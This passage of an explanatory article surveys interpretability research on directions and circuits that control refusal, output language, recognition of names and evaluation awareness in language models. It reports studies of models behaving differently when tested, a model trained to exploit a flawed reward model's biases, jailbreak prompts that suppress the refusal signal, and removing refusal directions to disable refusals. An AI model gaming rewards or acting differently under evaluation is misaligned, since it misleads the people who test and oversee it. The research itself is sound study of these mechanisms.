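*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a real example, in which the contrast is between declining a question and answering it wrongly. The difference of means lay almost entirely in the plane where the activations varied most (96% of its length), compared with 47% for the classifier's direction. In the same paper, steering along the classifier's direction and steering along the write vector of a sparse autoencoder latent had different effects on the model's internal activations but indistinguishable effects on its behaviour. A low cosine between two directions is therefore poor evidence that they control different behaviours.

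### Many components write to a direction, and many read from it

Since the stream is a sum, its value along a direction is a sum too. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length one and $o_c$ is what component $c$ adds to the stream, then

$$x \cdot \hat v = \sum_c o_c \cdot \hat v$$

A value of 10 along the direction $\hat v$ could come from one neuron that contributes 10 or from fifty that contribute 0.2 each. Steering doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the researcher adds $10\hat v$ directly and bypasses the components that normally produce it.

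The behaviour may likewise depend on one of the components that read the direction or on thousands of them. Leaving normalisation aside, adding $\alpha \hat v$ changes the input of every later neuron $u$ by $\alpha\,(\hat v \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$, and also changes the input of every later attention head.

Finding that one direction controls a behaviour therefore locates the behaviour less precisely than finding that one neuron does. A neuron is a specific component with known read weights, which show what activates it. Finding a direction identifies a quantity that affects the behaviour, but not which components set it or respond to it.

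### One direction for refusal, or several?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim of this kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that controlled refusal. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, so it was sufficient for refusal. It was also necessary on the harmful requests they tested, since removing it largely stopped the model from refusing them.

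Neither result shows that it was the only such direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others with gradient descent instead of averages. They looked for a set of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\}, \quad \text{without the zero vector}$$

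A cone is the set of all weighted sums of some vectors, here refusal directions, in which no weight is negative. Two perpendicular vectors give a quarter of a plane, and three give an eighth of a three-dimensional space. The weights can't be negative because a negative multiple of a refusal direction would push the model away from refusing.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. Higher-dimensional cones were less reliable because more of the directions sampled from them had little effect, and reliability fell faster in small models. This may be because larger models have more room for distinct directions. The residual stream has 1,536 entries in the smallest Qwen model and 5,120 in the largest.

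Every direction in a multidimensional cone can steer refusal even if later layers read refusal from a single direction $c$. If the tendency to refuse is $R = x \cdot c$, where $x$ is the activation, then adding any vector with a positive component along $c$ raises $R$. For example, five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, with $c$. Their non-negative mixtures form a five-dimensional cone, and adding any nonzero vector in it makes refusal more likely, although only the component along $c$ has an effect. Any one of the five vectors must be about 2.2 times as long as a vector along $c$ to raise $R$ by the same amount.

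Removal is more informative. If the stream's refusal signal is $ac$, removing one of the five vectors lowers $R$ only from $a$ to $0.8a$. Wollschläger and colleagues also required that removing each of their directions stop the model from refusing. This is harder to explain with a single readout, unless a 20% drop in the signal is enough to stop a refusal.

They also asked whether perpendicular directions are independent. Within a single layer they are, because removing one doesn't change the residual stream's value along the other. But later layers compute with the altered stream, so their output may change along both directions. When the researchers removed either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the model's activations in later layers became less aligned with the other.

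They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if removing $\mu$ leaves the cosine between the activations and $\lambda$ unchanged at every layer considered, and removing $\lambda$ does the same for $\mu$. They added this condition to the search as a penalty and found several nearly independent directions that each affected refusal, though those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together had a larger effect than removing one. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers had no larger effect than removing one, so those were probably versions of the same signal.

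This is decent evidence that refusal has more than one route through the network. It is weaker evidence about which routes the model normally uses, because gradient descent selects directions only for whether they work, though specially constructed text could change the activations along one of the independent directions. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that the search might not find fully distinct mechanisms, because all the directions were optimised towards the same target responses.

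### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues varied the reason for refusing and computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt. Some concerned harm, such as hate speech or help with a crime. Others were incomplete requests, requests that needed abilities the model lacks, or requests that treated the model as a person with a body. One set contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

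In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were almost perpendicular. The safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests.

The method alone can produce a cosine of 0.5, so this value doesn't show that two directions are half shared and half distinct. Ten of the 11 directions start from the same average over harmless prompts. If that average and the averages for two kinds of refused prompt were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would be two of its sides, with an angle of 60 degrees between them and a cosine of 0.5. The cosines therefore can't show whether the 11 kinds have a refusal signal in common.

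Steering is better evidence. Joad and colleagues tested each model on 200 prompts, half of which it normally refused. When they pushed Gemma along any of the 11 directions, it refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B mostly behaved the same way. The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals they produced. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to answers stressing that it isn't human, the one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions led to warnings about harm or illegality.

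The effects did vary somewhat between directions. All effective directions look alike when refusal rates are near 100%, but at weaker strengths the non-safety directions took effect a little more gradually. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed the refusal rate (50% of prompts that should be refused and 47% of harmless ones).

Removing directions showed the differences between the 11 categories more clearly. After Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, the models stopped refusing most safety-related prompts but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories affected refusals much more broadly.

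### How both findings can hold

A small model shows how directions can differ in angle, act alike when added and act differently when removed. Suppose the direction for refusals of kind $i$ has two parts of equal length, a core $c$ common to all kinds and a part $s_i$ specific to that kind. If all of these are perpendicular and have length one, then

$$\hat r_i = \frac{c + s_i}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat r_i \cdot \hat r_j = \frac12 \;\text{ for } i \ne j$$

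Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the stream's value along $c$ is above 4, and that the specific part affects only the wording. A push of about 14.1 along $\hat r_A$ adds $10c + 10s_A$, and the same push along $\hat r_B$ adds $10c + 10s_B$. Both raise the value along $c$ by 10, so the model refuses in both cases, but with different wording.

Suppose the model refuses a prompt for reason B, with a stream of $10c + 10s_B$. Removing $\hat r_B$ eliminates the signal. Removing $\hat r_A$ leaves $5c - 5s_A + 10s_B$. The core value falls only to 5, which is above 4, so the model still refuses. Removing $\hat r_A$ would have ended the refusal if the model had refused for reason A.

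The sparse autoencoder results of Joad and colleagues are consistent with this. For each kind of refusal, they ranked latents by how much more often they fired on refused harmful prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. A few latents ranked highly for many kinds of refusal, and many others for only one or a few, such as latents associated with legal disclaimers. Steering along the average write vector of ten latents also produced refusals, while steering with random latents had a much weaker effect. For each kind of refusal, the direction reconstructed from refusal latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the difference-of-means direction.

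Still, the core depends partly on the dictionary. Some of the common latents seemed to be about harm on one dataset and about the model's limitations on another, so they may be broad latents that a larger dictionary would split. The analysis also covered only the token position immediately before the answer, where different reasons for refusing may already have led to the same decision.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of dimensions needed to control refusal reliably by both addition and removal. For harmful requests, one dimension was enough in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, with one exception in Llama.

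They also studied refusals unrelated to safety by instructing the models to refuse everything, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing five dimensions had little effect on these refusals in Llama, while in Qwen it changed them but also damaged the text. Removing the safety direction also did little to stop the instructed refusals.

A difference in method could explain part of this. Wang and colleagues computed the safety directions at the end of the prompt, before any answer, but the general ones at the end of a complete refusal or helpful answer. By then the model has already refused, so the general directions may encode the refusal it has just written instead of what led to it. The safety direction failed to stop instructed refusals, and that result is better evidence that one direction doesn't control every kind of refusal, because this objection doesn't apply to it.

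Refusals for lack of knowledge may also be different. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the activations of six models on 213 matched sets of four prompts. At every layer, activations were less similar between prompts refused for lack of knowledge and prompts refused for safety than between their matched controls. So if the two kinds of refusal share a direction, similar wording is unlikely to be the reason.

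The refusal direction can also depend on the language. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, reported that refusal directions are parallel across languages and that a direction from one language works in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found this for Belarusian but not for Bashkir, Tajik or Yoruba. At layer 30, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of −0.01. But the Bashkir signal was strongest around layers 35 to 40, so a comparison at one fixed layer can miss it. The claims about parallel directions therefore hold for languages well covered by safety training, and perhaps for some close relatives.

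### Judging a request harmful and declining it

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the difference between their mean activations on the two sets mixes harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by using harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

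They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the first position, the exceptions tended to group by content, so an accepted harmful request lay closer to other harmful requests. At the second, they tended to group by what the model did, so the same request lay closer to other accepted requests.

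Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Steering Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 along either direction made them refuse harmless requests. By this measure the two directions look the same, as do Joad and colleagues' 11 directions.

To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, the researchers added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. It normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

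This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, since "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal word. The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" means "harmless" in this test but also resembles the start of a refusal. The push could have made the model more inclined to judge the request harmful while also raising the score of "No" enough to hide this. Answers with neutral labels, such as A and B, would avoid the problem. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" is not declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by eliciting refusal words.

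The refusal direction is a driver. The harmfulness direction carries a detector's signal, but it is also a driver because pushing along it causes refusals. The simplest explanation is that the model detects harm when it reaches the end of the request, then turns that signal into a refusal over the next few tokens. Neither step is the single location of the behaviour, just as no single component was in the earlier three-component chain that produces French.

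The harmfulness and refusal signals can also change separately in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. They also found that the harmfulness signal varies more between types of risk than the refusal signal does.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied what information the refusal decision depends on. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson built a three-dimensional subspace for moral content from stories, fables and ethics questions, then copied increasingly large parts of it from the model's run on one request into its run on the other. Copying larger parts kept increasing the effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusals stopped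 growing at the level a single direction for harm could produce. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the subspace.

In OLMo-3, refusal depends much more on a narrow signal about harm than on the broader moral content that the model can represent. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, however, responded to broad moral content. The sample was too small to tell whether Qwen2.5-7B's did too.

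Reblitz-Richardson also compared the refusal direction with a direction for moral disapproval at the token before the answer. In OLMo-3 their cosine was 0.10, which is no sign of a connection, because the activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and with so few dimensions even unrelated directions can easily reach 0.4. A cosine of 0.10 would be more notable if the activations varied across all 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. This is another reason to be careful with the angles between refusal directions, which researchers often measure at the same token.

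### A direction for the output language

Some directions can also control the output language, which is easier to measure than refusal. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested seven models from four families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters, and generated about 1.32 million texts.

At each layer, Srivastav ran principal component analysis on the activations for translated sentence pairs, instead of taking a difference of means. This analysis finds the perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most. Of the first 150 axes, Srivastav kept the one that best separates the two languages, as a vector $d$ of length one. The vector therefore excludes any information about language on the other 149 axes.

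The steering strength has a natural unit here. If $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along the axis, the new activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\, d$$

A strength of $\alpha = 1$ moves an average English activation to the position of an average Chinese one along the axis. If the languages differed only in that position, this strength should be enough.

In Qwen 3.5-2B, pushing the activations along the language axis at layer 18 of 24 with a strength of 5 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from almost nothing to 99.4%. A push of the same size in a random direction raised it to only 2.7%. Pushing the opposite way with a strength of 2 reduced the share from 89% to 0.3%. Moving along the axis is therefore enough to switch the language. However, the push towards Chinese was five times the usual distance between the languages, so, as with Liu's doses,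 the model may never reach such a state when it writes Chinese without intervention.

Steering worked in all four model families, but no layer was best for all models. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese worked mainly in layers 17 to 23 and was weaker around layer 12, while steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range of layers. Steering strongly in the last layers often led to repetitive text.

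In the English–Chinese and English–Spanish experiments, switching to English was more stable than switching away from it, as one might expect if English is a default that the models easily return to. The pattern did not carry over consistently to Chinese and Spanish, so the effect depends on the language pair as well as the model. The largest model's results cover only selected layers, so they can show whether steering works at that size but not the full range of layers where it works.

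Steering at a suitable layer and strength could change the language of an answer while largely preserving its meaning and the model's performance on simple science questions. This supports the idea of a separate signal for language. But language probes miss the trigger signal in Gaperon-8B's middle layers, which suggests that some causes of a language switch may not act through this axis.

### A direction for being tested

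A model may behave differently in tests than with real users, which would make the test results misleading. The condition here, called evaluation awareness, is harder to define than a language. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed a direction for it from only 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they presented the situation as a conversation with a real user or with an AI evaluator.

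They then used the direction as a probe on very different text, to separate real conversations from questions in an honesty test. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random test question as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer. Scores at other layers were often much worse, and some in the Olmo models fell below 0.5, which means the probe tended to rank the two in the wrong order. When applied to the last token in Nemotron-49B, the probe worked only in the earliest layers.

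The scores show that the direction responds to a real difference between the two sets, but that difference may not be about being tested. Test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic, style and length, and the direction could be responding to those instead. Heidari and colleagues matched all three within their 16 pairs, which makes this less likely. It doesn't rule it out, because a direction can respond to properties that played no part in constructing it.

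The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model rated their answers from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The probe's scores for the prompts also predicted these ratings poorly, with a rank correlation that never exceeded 0.19.

This correlation would have been low even with a good probe, because so few answers scored above 0. In Olmo3-32B, 6.1% did, so even a probe that ranked all of those above all the others would reach a correlation of only about 0.41. Random directions are a more informative comparison, and in four of the six models they reached a higher peak correlation than the probe did.

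Yet steering along the same direction changed what the models wrote. Heidari and colleagues tested four models, using steering vectors up to roughly as long as a typical activation. The average rating rose by at most about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The effect was irregular in Qwen3-32B, and many settings produced empty answers. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect because the ratings were already close to 0.

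The direction detects test questions fairly well, and steering along it makes some models remark on testing, but its value without steering hardly predicts those remarks. The signal may usually be too weak to affect the answer. It is also possible that steering with a vector built from mentions of an "AI evaluator" simply puts the topic of evaluators into the text. The ratings measured signs of awareness in the wording, so they don't show whether steering also made the models more honest or more careful.

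The Olmo models are useful for studying where the direction comes from because their developers released versions from several stages of training. The base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on preferences between answers, and the "Think" stage on reasoning.

| Stage | Olmo3-7B: answers rated above 0 | Olmo3-32B: answers rated above 0 | Olmo3-7B: peak steering effect | Olmo3-32B: peak steering effect |
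|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% | Smallest | Largest |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% | Larger | Smaller |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% | Larger again | About the same |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% | Largest | Larger again |

The base models could already separate test questions from conversations to some extent. Fine-tuning on example answers improved this separation and changed the direction, whose cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. The directions from the three later stages were practically identical, with cosines of at least 0.998.

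The effect of steering grew with every stage of training in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, it was greatest before any fine-tuning, then fell, and partly recovered at the last stage. Heidari and colleagues' summary, that the effect grows with every stage, is therefore true only of the smaller model. Since the direction barely changed after supervised fine-tuning, the later changes in its effect must come largely from how the rest of the network responds to it.

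## What do circuits for conditional behaviour look like?

Finding a direction that controls refusal does not identify which components set it and which respond to it. A circuit includes both, and the connections between them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit small enough to draw in full. The model uses it to follow a rule of the programming language Python, which requires quoted text to end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with.

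### Closing a string

The circuit works in two steps. First, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One, a quote detector, has a positive activation on both single and double marks. The other, a quote-type classifier, is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Then, at the position where the quoted text should end, an attention head in layer 10 attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

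To do this, the head computes a query $q$ at the current position, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ at every position $j$ up to that point. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q k_i}}$$

In this circuit, the query is always positive, the key comes from the quote detector, and the value comes from the type classifier. Suppose the query is 1, the key is 8 at the opening mark, and the keys and values of 20 other tokens are 0. The opening mark gets 99% of the attention weight. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head's output is 0.99 or −0.99, and its sign determines the closing mark.

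Neither neuron could do this alone. Without the quote detector, every key in the example would be 0, so the opening mark would get only 1/21 of the attention weight and the output would shrink to about 0.05. If the type classifier were missing instead, the head would still attend to the mark but would have nothing to copy.

Gao and colleagues count 12 nodes and 9 edges in this circuit, but only two of the nodes are neurons. The others are channels of the attention head, or entries of the residual stream that a component reads or writes. Each edge is a single nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one entry and writes to another therefore counts as three nodes and two edges, including the entries.

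They found such circuits by training a mask to remove as many nodes as possible while the model still gave the right answer a typical probability of about 86%. The circuit was sufficient for the task, because the model could still do it when they mean-ablated everything else. It was also necessary, because performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit's nodes.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

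A good description of a circuit should also predict what the model does on new kinds of input. Gao and colleagues tested this with a second rule, that a nested list must end with two closing brackets and a simple list with one. In their description, one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

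Suppose the signal is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. The signal averages 0.2 over a nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens, and 0.1 over a simple list of the same length, so the model closes both lists correctly. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should close only one bracket. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list should have the opposite effect, making the model close two brackets when only one is needed.

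The model made both mistakes. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests they too rely on something like an average. This is stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because many wrong descriptions would have fitted those examples equally well.

### What the small circuits cost

These circuits are small largely because Gao and colleagues trained the models to have few nonzero weights. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then connect to only a few entries of the stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. Circuits for the same 20 Python tasks were about 16 times larger in an ordinary (dense) model with equal loss on its training text.

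Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not scaled them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, and they picked ones that looked simple. For harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

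The string-closing circuit is therefore good evidence that a conditional behaviour *can* have a compact mechanism, but not that Llama closes strings with two neurons and a head. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and translated this change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of writing a single quote mark rose steeply. The dense model evidently represents the quote type in a way that can be changed through these maps, though it may use many more components to do so.

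Even in a sparse model, a small circuit may not be the only one that can produce a behaviour. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Fourteen of the circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, meaning they almost reproduced the model's prediction by themselves. Removing the circuit typically cut the probability of the predicted word to 12% of its original value, but in five cases more than 20% remained. Other neurons could partly replace the circuit, as in the toy network with an OR.

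### Two hundred neurons for one verb

In ordinary models, Arora and colleagues came closest to finding a compact circuit in their work on subject-verb agreement. About 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. For each of four sentence types, they selected the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs. One type puts a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

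For this type, they examined a larger circuit of 500 neurons. At "secretaries" and "near", most of the important neurons are in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One of them, in layer 17, fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the important neurons are mainly in the last few layers and relate to the verb's form. So the components that detect the condition are in different layers and at different positions from those that produce the behaviour.

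The count of 200 includes only MLP neurons. The tests replace the activations of other neurons but leave all attention heads running. Only heads can move information from "secretaries" to "cars", so the whole mechanism must be larger than those 200 neurons.

It also has far more connections than the nine in Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit. Arora and colleagues estimated the direct influence between pairs of the top 1,000 neurons, and needed about 100,000 of these connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. The comparison is rough, because each of these connections is an estimated influence rather than a single weight. But 100,000 connections are too many to check by hand, and Arora and colleagues say that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

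### From Dallas to Austin

Some conditions don't appear in the prompt. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to work out that the state is Texas. Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 such questions. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

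They then multiplied the activations of one group of neurons at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Doing this to any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states.

These results support the two-step account, but they leave 234 of the 257 neurons unexplained. The labels are also approximate, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. Because the researchers could choose the factor for each group, the experiment is better evidence of what the groups can do than of how much they normally contribute.

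One neuron in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. It belongs to the "say a capital" group and fires on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On most of the 50 questions, multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2 was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This neuron affects what kind of answer the model gives, while other neurons supply the particular city. Similarly, Liu's arithmetic neuron selected multiplication without computing the product.

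The six groups match those in an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same question with an attribution graph, which is a map of how parts of a model influence each other on one prompt. They built it in several steps:

1. They trained a dictionary of 30 million latents to take over the work of the model's MLP neurons.
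2. For the prompt in question, they added error terms to make up for what the latents miss, and copied the attention weights from the real model.
3. They calculated how strongly each latent influences later latents and the output, and removed the weak connections.
4. They grouped latents with related meanings by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested its predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the latents for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the graph predicted that specific answer and damage to the model would be unlikely to produce it. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

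### Hundreds of neurons for the output language

Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons involved in choosing the output language. They asked Llama for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. The contributions of hundreds of neurons clearly distinguished one language from the others, and no single neuron controlled the output language. These neurons appeared throughout the network, with a large peak in the final layers. Many seemed to handle a narrow part of a language, such as certain Arabic prefixes.

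This result is compatible with Liu's neuron that switches Qwen3-4B to Chinese, although the two seem to conflict. Many neurons may normally control the behaviour together, while one of them can control it alone if an experimenter changes its activation enough. Arora and colleagues also considered only neurons with high attribution scores in ordinary runs. Liu's neuron ranked near the bottom by a gradient score, so their search could have missed a similar neuron in Llama.

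### Recognising a name

A chatbot that declines questions about unknown people needs some way to tell them from known ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked the models for facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

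They then recorded which sparse autoencoder latents fired on the last token of each name. A latent's score was the share of known names on which it fired minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for latents that detect unknown names. To find general detectors, they ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types. The highest-ranked latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one fires on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another fires on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

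Both latents affected whether the chat model declined to answer. The unmodified model declined some of the 100 questions about unknown entities. When Ferrando and colleagues steered it with the unknown-entity latent, it declined almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

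The steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, a dose of $g = 2$ in Liu's terms. That is more than enough to make most models' text collapse, although Ferrando and colleagues applied it only to a few tokens of the prompt. In a second experiment, they changed every matrix that writes to the stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This suggests that the direction is necessary for many of the refusals. The second experiment is more informative about normal use because it involves no unusually large activations. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

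The latents also affected how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads in the upper layers move facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, and these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention even for known names. An unfamiliar name may therefore both encourage the model to decline and make facts harder to retrieve.

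Ferrando and colleagues trained both the latents and the detectors on the base model rather than the chat model. The base model has no training in declining questions, so chat training probably connected an existing detector to a new behaviour.

### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its connections. They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, and it responded with an apology for finding no record of him. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about his sport with "Pickleball".

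In the attribution graph, the apology comes from a group of "can't answer" latents. Latents that fire on almost any chat prompt activate this group, so the model declines by default. Latents for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan instead, latents for known entities and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" latents and the unfamiliar-name latents, and the model says "Basketball".

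A small formula captures the main idea. Let $b$ be the default input from the chat format, $u$ the input from unfamiliar-name latents and $k$ the suppression from known-answer latents. The activation of the "can't answer" latents is then

$$C = \max(0,\; b + u - k)$$

Suppose the model declines whenever $C$ is above 1. The numbers in the table are invented, but the outcomes correspond to Lindsey and colleagues' experiments.

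| Case | $b$ | $u$ | $k$ | $C$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Declines |
| Famous name | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Answers |
| Unknown name, known-answer latents activated | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Invents an answer |
| Famous name, known-answer latents suppressed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Declines |
| Famous name, unfamiliar-name latents activated | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Still answers |
| Familiar name, unknown fact | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Invents an answer |

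In the third case, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. The fourth case was less clear-cut than in the formula, because Claude only sometimes gave answers suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". The last case matches a natural mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-answer latents were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer.

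In the fifth case, the researchers expected the unfamiliar-name latents to cause a refusal, but they didn't. In the formula, these latents fail because the suppression from $k$ is too strong. That may also be the reason in Claude, but the experiment can't tell whether it is or whether the graph is incomplete.

A circuit like this complicates the search for a detector. The model declines when it does *not* recognise the name, but in the formula the default alone is enough to make it decline, since removing $u$ from the first case still leaves $C$ at 2. The essential detector is then the one that fires when this condition is absent, which here means when the model recognises the name. Gemma seems to differ, since removing the unknown-entity direction prevented many refusals. Either its default is weaker, or the direction that Ferrando and colleagues removed also carries part of the decision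 to decline.

### Habits from training

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a version of the model that had learned to get high scores from a flawed reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The supposed flaws include giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a rhyme about the task itself. Each habit the model learned from these flaws is a conditional behaviour, with a topic as its condition.

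Latents related to the reward model's flaws were active in every conversation, whatever its topic. In the graph for the extra rhyme, they combined with latents for poetry to produce the rhyme. Suppressing the flaw-related latents lowered the rhyme's probability from about 48% to 12%. It also almost eliminated another behaviour, in which the model follows advice about law schools with a reminder to call the emergency number or to vote. These circuits resemble an AND of an always-on signal and a topic detector.

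The habit of suggesting chocolate, which the model was directly trained to do, worked differently. Latents for ordinary cooking topics such as herbs promoted "chocolate" more strongly than the flaw-related latents did. Still, suppressing the flaw-related latents changed the suggested soup ingredient from "chocolate" to "vegetables". Similar habits in one model can therefore depend on the same components to very different degrees.

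### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does on the prompt. For instance, interventions on Claude's "can't answer" circuit had to be large compared with the latents' normal activations, which suggests that the circuit as described is missing important parts.

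Because the attention weights are copied from the real model, a graph can include what a head moves but not why the head attends where it does. If Claude resembles Gemma, where an unfamiliar name changes the attention of the heads that retrieve facts, the graph would not explain how the name causes that change.

The method also guarantees some of the agreement between graphs and interventions. The researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the effects within those layers have to match the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

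### One rule, 35 components

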